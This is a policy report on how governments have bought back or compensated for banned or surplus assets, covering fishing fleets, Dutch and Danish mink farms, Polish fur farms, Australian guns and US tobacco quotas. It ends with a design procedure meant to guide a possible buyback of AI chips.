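### What the remaining fleet gained

Two studies have tested whether the Pacific groundfish buyback was worth its cost to the fishers who paid for it. Holland and colleagues used a later rule change, which in 2011 divided the catch into individual quotas based mainly on each permit's catch from 1994 to 2003. The owners who had stayed received the departed boats' share, so its yearly value is one measure of what they gained from the buyback.

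From 2011 to 2014, that extra quota was worth an average of $4.1 million a year at the prices fishers paid each other for it, more than the $2.9 million a year the fleet needed to repay its debt on time. The result is less clear from the boats' accounts. The quota earned $5.3 million a year after running costs such as fuel and wages, but only $2.4 million after fixed costs such as equipment and maintenance. The real figure is probably between those two, because a boat that catches more fish needs some extra equipment but doesn't have to double everything.

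The boats that gained most did not pay the most in fees. Boats that fish for Pacific whiting paid $1.9 million in fees but received extra quota worth only about $0.6 million a year, because the boats that left had caught very little whiting. The rest of the groundfish fleet paid $1.4 million and received extra quota worth $3.5 million.

This method can't show what the fleet would have earned without the buyback. Strabo and colleagues estimated that by comparing ports, since the auction removed most of the trawling from some ports and very little from others. Among 70 trawlers that fished every year from 1994 to 2010, yearly revenue rose by 1.4 percent for each percentage point of their port's groundfish revenue that the buyback removed. The average reduction was 28 percentage points, which implies a 47 percent increase in revenue. These trawlers caught more fish per trip without making noticeably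 more trips, and the gains lasted until the new quota system began. They found no clear benefit for boats using traps or lines, or for trawlers as a group when they included those that fished only in some years.

Over seven years, the 70 trawlers gained $23.9 million after running costs and fees. Before fees, they gained $4.66 for every dollar they paid in fees. That ratio overstates the return, because the fees started two years late and were too low to repay the loan. With steady repayments over 30 years, the gain would have been $1.52 per dollar, or $1.19 if fishers had also paid the taxpayers' $10 million. Even these lower figures may understate the gain, because they count the whole loan against boats that made up only about half of the trawl fleet.

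| Share of the port's groundfish revenue bought out | Average net gain per remaining trawler, 2004–10 |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | –$10,000 |
| 10–20% | $432,000 |
| 20–40% | $299,000 |
| Over 40% | $596,000 |

Every groundfish trawler paid the same 5 percent fee, so owners in the least affected ports helped pay for gains elsewhere. *Vessel Buybacks in Purse Seine Tuna Fisheries*, a 2013 modelling study by the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, found that a buyback could remove more boats if remaining owners didn't all have to contribute on the same terms.

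One weakness of the comparison between ports is that, before the buyback, revenue in the ports that would lose the most boats was already falling relative to the others. Strabo and colleagues calculate that if this decline would have continued without the buyback, the true benefit is larger than their estimate. But if those ports were having a few bad years and would have recovered anyway, their estimate includes some of that recovery. A separate test using crab boats offers some reassurance. The buyback also removed crab permits, in a different pattern across ports, and crab boats' revenue rose by 0.9 percent for each percentage point removed.

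Both studies count only the gains to owners who stayed. Crews usually receive nothing when an owner sells, and a port can lose much of the business that served its boats. The buyback removed 88 percent of the groundfish trawlers in Crescent City, California, and all of those in Bellingham, Washington.

### What has to accompany the purchase

A voluntary buyback has a lasting effect only if other rules stop people from replacing what the government bought. The most basic rule is a limit on entry, which Squires and colleagues treat as a precondition because a buyback makes a fishery more profitable, and those profits attract new boats if entry is open. New England's experience shows that the limit must also cover people who hold a permit but don't use it.

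The government also has to end the race to fish. In the Bering Sea, Congress ordered the purchase of nine of the 30 factory trawlers, which catch pollock and process it on board, and closed the fishery to additional ones. It also made it easier for the other 21 to form a cooperative with a guaranteed share of the catch. Once each member knew how much it could catch, extra boats only added costs. In 1999 the cooperative voluntarily left four more trawlers idle and still caught its full share.

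Pacific groundfish fishers waited eight years for individual quotas, but the government set the reference date for those quotas at the time of the buyback. Catches after 2003 wouldn't count, so nobody could earn a larger quota by buying a bigger boat and fishing harder in the meantime. Strabo and colleagues think this is probably why the gains lasted. They have no similar fishery without a reference date for comparison, but their explanation fits what happened in New England and British Columbia, where remaining owners still had to compete for fish.

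Conditions on sellers need to be in the law from the start, because an agency may not be able to add them later. GAO recommended keeping sellers out of any fishery that already had too many boats, but the Department of Commerce doubted it had the authority to stop a seller from buying a boat in another fishery or returning as a captain or crew member.

None of these rules applies to boats from other countries. When Italy bought out boats that caught swordfish with drift nets in the Mediterranean, other countries' fleets expanded to take the fish. A buyback of tuna boats organised by Japan and an international industry group did better, although some fleets outside the agreement still grew. Japan had an advantage because it is the main market for sashimi-grade tuna, and an owner who can't sell there would struggle to make a profit.

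## Paying businesses to close early: Dutch mink farms

Dutch mink farmers' sheds and cages had almost no market value because nobody else had a use for them, unlike the guns, quotas and fishing boats in the earlier programmes. When the government brought its ban on mink farming forward from 2024 to 2021, farmers mainly lost three years of fur sales, and officials had to estimate what they would have earned. They applied one formula to every farm and paid about 150 farmers without auditing their accounts. A court later rejected two of the formula's deductions, which raised the cost by more than a quarter.

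### Eleven years' notice instead of payment

In 1999, the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, first called for an end to mink farming, arguing that producing fur did not justify keeping a solitary predator in cages. The law did not follow until January 2013. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the explanatory memorandum to a later bill, existing farms could continue until 1 January 2024 if they registered within four weeks. These farms could not expand and could change hands only in special circumstances.

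The 2013 law did not pay farmers for lost profits. The government relied instead on the long notice period and some smaller subsidies. A junior minister later listed the subsidies in a parliamentary debate as €28.8 million for demolishing or converting farm buildings, €4.5 million for a social and economic plan, and €0.4 million for pension losses (Tweede Kamer, *Uitspraken College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven in de beroepszaken betreffende nadeelcompensatie*, 2026).

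Farmers and their federation sued in 2014, arguing that the law violated their right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. A district court agreed and suspended the ban. The appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, mainly because farmers could have foreseen the ban and had eleven years to prepare. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2016, and the European Court of Human Rights declared the farmers' complaint inadmissible in 2017.

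The Dutch courts held that future income counts as property only if the owner has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. But they accepted that the ban affected the farmers' property by reducing what their existing land, buildings and equipment could earn.

The notice period saved the government money but did little to close farms early. The Netherlands had about 1 million breeding female mink in 2013 and still had 950,000 in 2017–18, according to *Economisch gevolgen voortijdig stoppen pelsdierhouderij*, a Wageningen Economic Research study by van Horne, Baltussen and Bergevoet. The number fell to 701,000 by 2020, but low fur prices explain at least part of that drop. A Dutch pelt sold for about €68 in 2013 and less than €20 in 2019. By September 2020, the demolition and conversion scheme had covered only ten sites.

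### Bringing the ban forward

Mink on Dutch farms began catching the coronavirus in April 2020. The government had been planning a voluntary closure scheme, but dropped it on 28 August, when 42 farms had been infected. In a letter quoted in *Advies omtrent nadeelcompensatie aspecten* (van Lenthe, Luijendijk and Fourie, 2020), the government told parliament that a voluntary scheme could not guarantee that every farm would close. Any that stayed open might keep the virus circulating. The government therefore chose to end mink farming by law after that autumn's pelting season.

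The timing of the ban reduced the farmers' losses. Mink mate in March and give birth in spring, and farmers kill most of the young for their pelts in November and December. A winter ban let uninfected farms sell their last crop of pelts and stopped them from breeding another. The ministry also asked farmers to pelt their remaining breeding females before the end of the year, and assured them that this wouldn't reduce their compensation.

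The farms closed quickly. By 23 November, twelve weeks after the announcement, 44 sites had finished pelting and had no mink left, and 12 were still pelting about 120,000 animals, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2020). The authorities had already emptied another 70 sites by culling their herds. The ban took effect on 8 January 2021, nineteen weeks after the announcement. Because culling had emptied more than half of the sites, the speed is weak evidence of how fast healthy businesses would close for money alone.

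Members of parliament asked why farmers should be paid when the courts had ruled that the ban due in 2024 required no compensation. The agriculture minister replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), that the courts had found that the law struck a fair balance because it gave farmers eleven years' notice. Removing three of those years upset that balance, so the state would pay for the early closure but not for the ban itself.

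### Pricing three lost years

Van Horne and colleagues estimated what a farm would lose by closing in spring 2021 instead of spring 2024. Their standard farm had 1,500 breeding females and one full-time owner. Each female produced 5.5 pelts a year, which sold for €25.25 each, the average price over the previous five years.

| Yearly figures for a farm with 1,500 females | € |
|---|---|
| Fur sales | 208,310 |
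| Feed, health care and other costs of keeping animals | –91,980 |
| General business costs | –20,000 |
| What the owner could earn in another job | –30,630 |
| Yearly loss from closing | 65,700 |

Over three years the loss came to €197,100, or €131.40 per female mink. The loss per female was almost the same on large and small farms, so a single rate was reasonable. Van Horne and colleagues estimated the whole industry's loss at €90 million to €120 million.

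The estimate depended heavily on the price of fur. A change of €1 per pelt, about 4 percent, would change the industry's total by €13.3 million, or about 12 percent, because most costs do not vary with the price. According to the study, past prices were not a sound basis for a forecast. Auction houses were failing to sell many of their pelts, and farmers could store pelts for years while waiting for a better price. An AI company claiming lost profits would have a shorter price record.

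The ministry also hired van Lenthe and colleagues at the valuation firm Van Ameyde. They recommended using past prices but leaving out the 2010–13 boom, since pelts otherwise sold for €20 to €30. The ministry chose €24 per pelt. One party wanted a longer average that included 2013, which would have raised the price. Another asked why the ministry had left out 2020, since including that year would have lowered the price.

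#### From fur prices to a formula

The Dutch agriculture ministry (Ministerie van LNV) issued the final rules in February 2021 in its *Besluit van de Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit*. At €24 a pelt, the standard farm would sell €198,000 of fur a year. The ministry subtracted €121,980 for labour and the costs of keeping animals, which left €76,020, or about €51 per female mink.

This was more than the €43.80 a year in the Wageningen study, even though the ministry used a lower fur price. The rate was higher mainly because the ministry did not subtract general business costs, which it assumed farmers would still have to pay after closing. If it had subtracted the study's figure of €20,000 for these costs, the rate would have been about €37. At €21 a pelt, roughly the price at a September 2020 auction in Copenhagen, the ministry's method would have given a rate of €34.

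Each farmer's payment had four parts:

- Lost income = permitted number of breeding females × €51 × 3 years
- Owners' income while they found other work = number of full-time owners × 2 × €66,500
- Staff costs = 60 percent of the severance pay owed to employees
- Lost exports of breeding stock = number of females reported in 2020 × €5

The ministry added these together and subtracted 15 percent for the ordinary risks of running a business.

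The second part replaced an owner's full income for one year and half of it for the next two, which owners could keep even if they found work sooner. The ministry paid only 60 percent of severance because farmers would have owed some of it in 2024 anyway. The fourth part compensated farmers who could not sell their breeding females abroad because of a ban on transporting mink.

For a healthy farm with 1,500 females, one full-time owner and no employees, the formula gives €314,500 after the 15 percent deduction. That is 60 percent more than the Wageningen study's €197,100. Most of the difference comes from the payment for the owner's income, because the study assumed the owner would find another job straight away.

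#### Which animals counted

The ministry calculated lost income from the number of females a farm was allowed to keep, not the number it had. It used the lowest of three figures: the farm's environmental permit, its nature permit if it had one, and the number it had declared in 2013. This prevented farms that had expanded illegally after 2013 from being paid for the extra animals. In April 2021, the Ministerie van LNV's *Wijziging van de Beleidsregel compensatie vervroegde beëindiging pelsdierhouderij* (2021) replaced the third figure with the number of housing places for breeding females, if the farm had declared that number.

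Permits were easy to check, and farmers could not increase their payments by buying more mink after the announcement. But a farm permitted to keep 4,000 females received the full amount for lost income even if it kept only 2,500. The Wageningen study had warned that paying for unused capacity could raise the total by 10 to 15 percent. The US Pacific groundfish auction had avoided a similar problem by scoring bids on past catches.

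The ministry preferred using standard rates to examining each farm's accounts because it was quicker and Dutch mink farms were similar. Even so, it budgeted €20 million for administration, including experts and appeals, or about €133,000 per recipient.

### One farm through the formula

The government published an example calculation, *Voorbeeldberekening nadeelcompensatie pelsdierhouderijbedrijf met 4.000 fokteven bij drie voorkomende situaties*, for a farm allowed to keep 4,000 breeding females. The owner works there for 0.8 of full-time hours, and the farm employs the equivalent of 1.87 full-time workers, each owed €20,000 in severance. The last row of the table shows the payment without interest or the two deductions that the court later rejected.

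| € | Healthy herd | Herd culled in 2020 | Empty throughout 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income (4,000 × €51 × 3) | 612,000 | 612,000 | 612,000 |
| Cost of buying new females (4,000 × €38) | 0 | –152,000 | –152,000 |
| Owner's income | 106,400 | 106,400 | 106,400 |
| Staff severance | 22,440 | 22,440 | 0 |
| Lost exports of breeding stock | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotal | 760,840 | 588,840 | 566,400 |
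| Deduction for business risk (15%) | –114,126 | –88,326 | –84,960 |
| Original payment | 646,714 | 500,514 | 481,440 |
| Payment without the rejected deductions | 760,840 | 740,840 | 718,400 |

#### Culled and empty farms

A farm without animals would have had to buy new ones to keep producing until 2024, so the ministry subtracted the cost of restocking. Farmers whose herds the authorities had culled had also received a separate payment for each animal.

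The Wageningen study put the cost of restocking at €54.88 per female, assuming one male for every four females. The ministry estimated €38. According to cull records, farms had fewer than one male per hundred females, because farmers pelt most males after the mating season. But a farm that restocks would need males for mating, so the study's higher figure seems more realistic.

Owners of farms that had been empty for all of 2020 could also claim. They had to show, for example with photographs, that the sheds and equipment had been fit for immediate use on 28 August 2020, the day of the announcement. A farm could have been empty for any length of time. The Party for the Animals thought this invited fraud and asked how officials would check that owners had planned to restart. The minister answered that eligibility had to rest on objective facts, so an owner's intentions would not count. That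 made claims easier to judge but meant paying some owners who might never have kept mink again.

#### Farms already leaving the industry

A farm that had accepted a final conversion subsidy by 28 August 2020 had promised not to restart and could not claim compensation. A farm that had received a demolition grant before that date could not claim either if it went on to complete the demolition. Three businesses had settled their subsidies before the announcement.

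The announcement also ended new demolition grants under the existing scheme. European Union state aid rules let a government pay a business to close capacity only if that capacity would otherwise stay open. Once a ban was certain, the farms would have to close anyway, so the government had to redesign the scheme and ask the European Commission to approve it again.

Farmers could sell their cages and other equipment abroad, including to mink farms. The Party for the Animals wanted to prevent this, but the minister thought a ban on sales would violate the farmers' property rights. The buyout therefore closed farms in the Netherlands without destroying their equipment, much as some fishing buybacks removed a permit without removing the boat.

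### What it cost, and what the court changed

Early reports put the cost of the closure at €180 million. The government set aside €150 million to compensate farmers for the lost years of production, and in November 2020 it also had €32 million for demolition and conversion. Some left-wing members of parliament thought this was too generous. GroenLinks, a green party, asked how the minister would justify paying mink farmers an average of more than €600,000 to restaurant owners, who had received much less during the pandemic. The Socialist Party objected to paying €150 million for at most three years of production. The farmers' organisations, however, wanted full compensation.

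In November 2021 the government expected to overspend by €12.6 million. The minister later told parliament that the final total for the first round was about €150 million for about 150 farmers (Ministerie van LVVN, the renamed agriculture ministry, *Uitspraken College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven in de beroepszaken betreffende nadeelcompensatie*, 2025). Because the total is rounded, it doesn't show how much of the expected overrun occurred.

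Some farmers appealed. On 2 October 2025 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such disputes, ruled in their favour in 54 cases. It accepted the use of standard rates but rejected the government's reasons for the 15 percent deduction and for the €38 deduction at culled and empty farms.

The 15 percent deduction had always been hard to justify. Farmers normally bear the risk of animal disease, which supported some deduction. But mink had rarely suffered from disease, and nobody could have expected a pandemic to cut short a notice period set by law. The advisers had suggested 10 to 20 percent. When GroenLinks asked why the figure was 15 and not 10 or 50, the minister referred to earlier court cases and the exceptional circumstances but did not give a calculation.

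For the example farm, the ruling adds 18 percent to the payment if the herd was healthy and 48 percent if it had been culled. The ministry expected to pay those who appealed at least €42.5 million more. According to the Ministerie van LVVN's internal memo, this figure includes interest but not administration or legal costs. The ministry had made the new payments by February 2026.

The minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) that the farmers who had not appealed received nothing extra, although they could ask the ministry to review their cases. There were 92 such cases, and treating them the same way as the farmers who had appealed would cost about €25 million. In April 2026 Caroline van der Plas, the leader of a farmers' party, moved that the government pay everyone, arguing that many families couldn't afford to fight the state in court. The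 junior minister replied that all farmers had had the same chance to object and that the original compensation had been decent. Van der Plas tried again in June with *Motie van het lid Van der Plas* (2026).

If the government paid everyone, compensation for the three lost years of notice would reach about €218 million. Under current rulings it is at least €192 million, or €64 million for each lost year. The original ban, with its full notice period, came with about €34 million of support in total. A long notice period can replace most of the compensation, but only if the government keeps to it.

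#### Owners who kept their animals on someone else's farm

The formula was also hard to apply to farmers who looked after other people's mink for a fee. The tribunal ruled that these farmers were entitled to compensation, but only for their actual losses, which officials would have to assess case by case. The owners of the animals had no claim under the rules, though the ministry had paid some of them. They could still sue in the civil courts. Companies that keep their AI chips in another firm's data centre have a similar arrangement, so the designers of a chip scheme would have to decide in advance whether to pay the chips' owner or the data centre operator.

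### Denmark: paying for a whole industry

Denmark was the world's largest producer of mink skins, with about 1,100 farms and 15 million to 17 million animals. On 4 November 2020, after officials found a mutated strain of the coronavirus that they feared could make vaccines less effective, the prime minister announced a cull of every mink in the country. To speed up the cull, the government offered farmers a bonus for each animal if they killed their herds within days.

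The Danish government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected areas. The agriculture minister resigned, and parliament did not pass the necessary law until late December, when most of the mink were already dead. The Dutch government moved more slowly but passed its law before the ban took effect. A bonus for acting quickly may help when days matter, but it also pushes owners to do something irreversible before anyone has checked whether the order is lawful.

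In January 2021 the Danish government and its allies in parliament agreed on a package of up to about 19 billion kroner (€2.5 billion). The Dutch government's compensation, court-ordered increases, demolition subsidies and budgeted culling costs add up to about €300 million. Denmark's package was about eight times as large, for three to four times as many mink.

The size of the herd explains part of the difference, and most of the rest comes from what each government paid for. Dutch farmers already had to close by 2024, so they lost three years of income. Danish farmers faced no such ban and could claim for the value of a business that might have continued indefinitely. Many had also lost that year's pelts, whereas healthy Dutch farms could sell theirs. Denmark's package also covered other businesses that depended on mink farming, such as feed producers.

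Danish farmers could suspend production rather than close permanently, but almost all accepted compensation for closing permanently. Valuation commissions then assessed the farms one by one, which took years. Individual valuation can match compensation to what each business was worth, rather than paying efficient and failing farms the same rate, but owners wait much longer for their money. The 19 billion kroner was an estimate made before those valuations, so the final cost may differ.

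### Poland: less money for those who wait

A Polish law signed in December 2025 bans new fur farms and requires existing ones to close by the end of 2033. Farmers who close early receive a percentage of their average yearly revenue from 2020 to 2024, and that percentage falls over time. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical farm with revenue of 4 million zloty a year.

| Farm closes by | Share of average yearly revenue | Payment (zloty) |
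|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 25% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 January 2028 | 20% | 800,000 |
| 1 January 2029 | 15% | 600,000 |
| 1 January 2030 | 10% | 400,000 |
| 1 January 2031 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Later | 0% | 0 |

Poland's payments are small by Dutch standards. A Polish farm can receive at most three months' revenue. The Dutch example farm would have sold about €528,000 of fur a year at the ministry's price, so its payment after the court ruling equalled about 17 months of revenue. But Polish farmers can stay open for eight years, while the Dutch had nineteen weeks.

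A Polish farm that closes by January 2027 gives up seven more years of production in return for a payment of a quarter of one year's revenue. If we ignore interest and the resale value of its equipment, the farm would do better to stay open if it expected an average profit of more than about 3.6 percent of revenue over those seven years. The offer is therefore most attractive to farms that are barely profitable, some of which would have closed anyway. More profitable farms have good reason to continue until 2033, unless they expect low fur prices or an earlier ban.

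## Choosing a design: compulsory or voluntary, fixed price or auction

The table compares the four programmes, with the Pacific groundfish auction representing the fishing buybacks. Costs are in late-2026 US dollars and include payments to owners and growers but not administration. Australian dollars are converted at 72 US cents, the 1997 rate that Reuter and Mouzos used, and euros at $1.18. Rounded multipliers then adjust for US inflation: 2.1 for the Australian payments, 1.8 for fishing, 1.5 for tobacco (spread over 2005–14) and 1.2 for the first round of Dutch payments.

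| | Australian guns | US tobacco quotas | Pacific groundfish | Dutch mink farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government bought | 640,000 guns | Rights to sell about 950 million pounds of leaf a year | 91 trawlers and 239 permits | Three lost years of production at about 150 farms |
| Participation | Compulsory | Compulsory abolition, optional payment | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| How it set the price | Published list based on market prices | Rate per pound set by Congress | Sealed bids ranked against past catch | Formula based on estimated income |
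| Total cost | $460 million | $14.4 billion | $82 million | At least $260 million |
| Unit cost | $720 a gun | $15 a pound | $900,000 a boat, with permits | $1.7 million a farm |
| Who paid | Taxpayers | Tobacco manufacturers and importers | Remaining fishers (78%) and taxpayers (22%) | Taxpayers |
| Time taken | 12 months of collection | Quotas ended within months, payments took ten years | Under five months | 19 weeks to close, over five years to settle payments |
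| Share of target removed | Unknown, perhaps 40–80% | All quotas | 40% of trawl revenue | All farms |
| Replacement blocked? | For banned types only | No | Mostly, but sellers could buy other boats | Yes, but farmers could sell equipment abroad |

Tobacco is the only case in which the government did nothing to stop others from replacing the producers who left, but the industry still shrank. About 57,000 farms harvested tobacco in 2002 and about 3,000 in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Support for Tobacco and the 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). Output in 2018–25 averaged 47 percent of its 2004 level. Few people wanted to replace the growers who left because demand for American leaf was falling. A chip buyback couldn't rely on this, since demand for AI chips is rising.

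### Compulsory or voluntary

A voluntary offer attracts the owners who value their property least. If a city offers $200 for any gun, a widow may well sell her late husband's rusty shotgun, but someone who carries a $600 pistol every day won't sell it. A ban applies to both owners, although the police still have to find the pistol or persuade its owner to give it up.

American cities have run hundreds of voluntary buybacks for guns that remained legal to own, which makes them a good test of payment without a ban. *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2025) identifies 339 of these buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Cities typically paid $25 to $450 a gun. The median buyback collected 157 guns, and the median rate was four guns for every 10,000 people in the county. At the national average of 1.2 guns per person, 10,000 people would own about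 12,000 guns, so a buyback at the median rate would remove about one gun in 3,000.

Ferrazares and colleagues estimated how gun crime changed after 94 buybacks in 43 cities, compared with places that had not held one at the time. They used monthly reports from 245 police agencies, each serving at least 50,000 people. They found no reduction, and could rule out with 95 percent confidence a fall of more than 1.2 percent in the first year. They also found no fall in gun homicides or suicides in death records. Gun crime rose by about 7 percent in the first two months, but under a more cautious statistical test, a rise that large would occur 15 percent of the time even if buybacks had no effect.

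The people who sold guns in buybacks were unlikely to be criminals. In case studies that Ferrazares and colleagues cite, 59 percent of sellers were over 55, and sellers' household incomes were typically well above average. About a quarter said the guns they sold were not in good working order, and more than half still had another gun at home.

This is good evidence against small buybacks at low prices, but it doesn't show whether a large one would work. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, points out that a meaningful effect could go undetected because buybacks collect so few guns. Removing one gun in 3,000 would be unlikely to cut crime by more than 1.2 percent, even if every gun were equally dangerous.

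Cities can't simply raise the price they pay for guns while shops still sell new ones. In 1974, Baltimore paid $50 each for about 13,500 guns. A federal agency refused to fund more, arguing that people could buy a gun for less than $50 and sell it to the police at a profit. A ban on new sales removes that limit on the buyback price.

A ban also brings in far more guns. The 339 American buybacks collected an average of 397 guns each, or about 135,000 in 25 years. Britain collected more than 162,000 in its compulsory handgun buyback of 1997, although Reuter and Mouzos found no evidence that the buyback reduced violent crime.

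Some fishing schemes combine compulsory and voluntary elements. According to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, when Japan bought out boats that fish with long lines of baited hooks, it could force owners to take part if too few volunteered, but it never had to. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, owners who wanted to stay had to buy 30 percent of their vessel units from other owners. These units determined how large a boat they could use. The government made the reduction compulsory but let the industry work out who would leave.

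### Fixed price or auction

Suppose five people own identical machines and the government wants to buy three. The owners would accept no less than $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, but officials don't know these amounts. In the auction, the three lowest bidders win and each receives what she bid.

| Method | Machines bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $20,000 | 2 | $40,000 |
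| Fixed price of $30,000 | 3 | $90,000 |
| Fixed price of $40,000 | 3, though four owners would sell | $120,000 |
| Auction, owners bid the least they would accept | 3 | $60,000 |
| Auction, owners know each other's limits | 3 | Just under $120,000 |

If owners bid the lowest price they would accept, the auction costs a third less than the best fixed price, because the government doesn't pay $30,000 to someone who would take $10,000. But owners have good reason to bid higher. If the three cheapest sellers know that the fourth won't accept less than $40,000, they can each bid just under that and still win.

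An auction saves money when the lowest prices owners would accept vary widely and neither officials nor rival owners can guess them. A fixed price is better when a reliable market price already exists, as it did for common guns in Australia. It is also quicker to administer, and owners of identical assets receive the same amount.

Officials can learn by running either method in several rounds. Taiwan's first fixed offers for fishing boats may have been too low, and it had to raise them later. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that repeated bidding is believed to have let British Columbia retire many more salmon boats, at lower cost, than a single round would have. But owners learn too, and may wait for a better price. A government can discourage waiting by announcing in advance that later payments will be lower.

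A reserve price, the most the government will pay, gives some protection against inflated bids. Texas calculates one for each shrimp licence it might buy, rejects any bid above it, and starts with the licences whose bids are furthest below it.

An auction doesn't help much when there are only a handful of sellers. If three people own the only three machines and the government wants them all, every bid wins. Even four or five sellers can easily agree not to undercut each other. In these cases an independent valuation is safer. British Columbia used one when it bought salmon boats in 1972. The largest AI data centres may have too few owners for an auction to work.

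### When the government needs every last one

Suppose the government in the example gains $1 million from removing all five machines but nothing from removing only four. Once it has bought four, it would still gain by paying the last owner any price below $1 million for a machine she values at $50,000. Every owner would therefore like to be last and has reason to refuse early offers, which economists call the hold-out problem.

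The price can also rise without any bargaining tactics. If five boats share a yearly profit of $500,000 equally, each earns $100,000. If three leave and the total profit stays the same, the other two earn $250,000 each and will want far more to stop fishing. An AI developer whose competitors had all sold up would be in a similar position.

A voluntary buyback can avoid the problem by stopping before it reaches the owners who ask the most, as the groundfish auction did. The Dutch government couldn't stop early with mink farms, because one remaining farm might have kept the virus circulating. Owners can't refuse a compulsory buyback, but the government must set a price the courts will accept.

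### Market value, book value or lost income

Suppose a company bought a machine for $100,000 two years ago. The company spreads the cost evenly over four years in its accounts, but the machine should last for five. Similar machines sold for $70,000 just before the ban. The company expects the machine to earn $35,000 a year, after running costs, for three more years.

| Basis | Calculation | Payment |
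|---|---|---|
| Book value | $100,000 minus two years of depreciation at $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Market value before the ban | Second-hand price on the reference date | $70,000 |
| Lost income | $35,000 a year for three years, discounted at 5 percent | $95,000 |

Book value is easy to audit but depends on accounting choices. If the company had spread the cost over five years, it would receive $60,000 for the same machine. Market value is usually better evidence of the machine's worth, because buyers have risked their own money on what it will earn.

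If anyone could earn $95,000 with the machine, buyers would bid its price up towards that figure. The extra $25,000 probably comes from the company's customers, its staff's skill or an optimistic forecast. The company could use some of those customers and staff to earn money in another business, so a payment for lost income should subtract what the owner can earn elsewhere.

Disagreements about such deductions can change compensation estimates substantially. In 2008 the Dutch agricultural research institute LEI estimated that an immediate ban on mink farming would require €638.5 million in compensation. The consultancy CE Delft reviewed the estimate for an anti-fur campaign group and reduced it to €490.8 million. Its *Peer review of LEI report on phasing out mink farming* argues that LEI ignored what farmers could earn in other work and overestimated the loss of capital.

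For a ban with ten years' notice, LEI estimated €535.6 million and CE Delft €16.5 million. CE Delft reasoned that farmers would have time to change jobs and cancel investments they couldn't recover. Instead of compensation, the government later gave eleven years' notice, which the courts accepted, and made €36 million available for demolition grants and other support, according to a government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications site. Farmers may have lost more than that, but CE Delft's estimate was much closer to what the state had to pay.

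Denmark's experience shows how errors grow when a government pays for many years of income. A rule on Retsinformation, the official Danish legal database, valued the pelts farmers would have produced from 2021 to 2029 at 332.75 kroner each (about €45), adjusted for the quality of the herd. The Dutch ministry had used €24. The Danish finance ministry raised its estimate of the total from about 18 billion to 29.5 billion kroner, and Courthouse News quotes a left-wing politician's complaint that "compensation had run wild". The Local's *Danish mink fur breeders received too much compensation* (2024), citing the news site Zetland, reports that Denmark could have saved 10 billion kroner by using the price that the accounting firm Ernst & Young thought most likely.

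### Whether compensation is worth the money

Critics argue that a government wastes its money if owners would have obeyed the ban anyway. Some people do comply for nothing. During Australia's gun buyback, owners in New South Wales handed in 155,000 banned guns, and received no payment for another 37,000 unregistered guns of types that were still legal. The US tobacco buyout is a clearer case. Congress could have ended the quotas without paying anyone, so the $14.4 billion bought only political support.

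Compensation can also encourage people to invest in things the government is about to ban. Suppose a plant costs $1 million to build. It will earn $1.3 million if it stays legal but only $200,000 if a ban closes it early, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Average earnings are $750,000, so the plant isn't worth building. If the government promises to refund the building cost after a ban, the owner's average earnings, including the refund, rise to $1.25 million and the plant is worth building.

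It is hard to tell how often owners buy more of something because they expect the government to compensate them for it. DutchNews' *Banning mink farming ‘to cost €500m’* (2008) reports that the number of breeding mink had grown by about 40 percent while the number of farms stayed the same. The Dutch parliament had been calling for an end to the industry since 1999, but the bill it was debating in 2008 offered farmers no compensation, so they may have expanded because they expected good fur prices. A government can reduce the problem by setting an early reference date and refusing to pay for anything bought after it.

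The main argument for paying is speed. Giving owners long notice is cheaper, but a government that thinks something is dangerous may be unwilling to leave it in use for ten years. According to the European Commission, Denmark's bonus for culling mink quickly had a deadline of 13 days. Payment can also win owners' consent, as it did among the Pacific fishers.

Claims for payment also help officials learn what people own, as when unregistered guns turned up in Victoria. Even the Dutch ministry, which licensed every mink farm, underestimated how many farmers would take part. In its letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government gave this as the main reason for the overspend it expected in 2021.

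The threat of punishment alone may not persuade owners to hand over hidden property. Reuter and Mouzos cite a New South Wales study of 284 people convicted mainly of having a gun without a licence. Only 11 went to prison, and most received just a fine. The fines averaged A$439, slightly less than the buyback's average payment for a gun. For an owner who compared the two, the payment was a stronger reason to come forward than the likely penalty.

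Compensation is easiest to justify when owners can hide the asset and the government needs it soon. It helps less when officials already know where the assets are, as with a quota or a very large data centre, though the law may still require it. None of the four programmes varied its payments in a way that would show how much paying owners increased compliance.

### A decision procedure

1. **Stop replacement.** Ban or limit new assets of the same kind before buying old ones. Otherwise owners can use the money to upgrade.
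2. **Decide how much has to go.** If one remaining owner could defeat the purpose, make surrender compulsory. If a partial reduction is enough, start with volunteers and keep compulsion as a fallback.
3. **Set the reference date.** Choose a date before the announcement, and don't pay for anything bought later.
4. **Give as much notice as is safe.** Pay only for losses that owners can't avoid in that time.
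5. **Choose what to value.** Use market prices from before the ban if they exist. If not, estimate lost income, subtract what owners can earn elsewhere, and check how much the total changes if the main price assumption is wrong.
6. **Choose how to set the price.** For a compulsory scheme, publish a price list for standard items and use independent valuations for unusual ones. For a voluntary scheme with many competing sellers, hold an auction with binding bids and a reserve price, and rank bids by how much activity each dollar removes. With only a few sellers, use independent valuations.
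7. **Make hiding a bad bet.** If officials can't easily find the assets, pay promptly and close to full value, and reduce the payment after a fixed deadline.

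## Buying back AI chips: counting, pricing and collecting them

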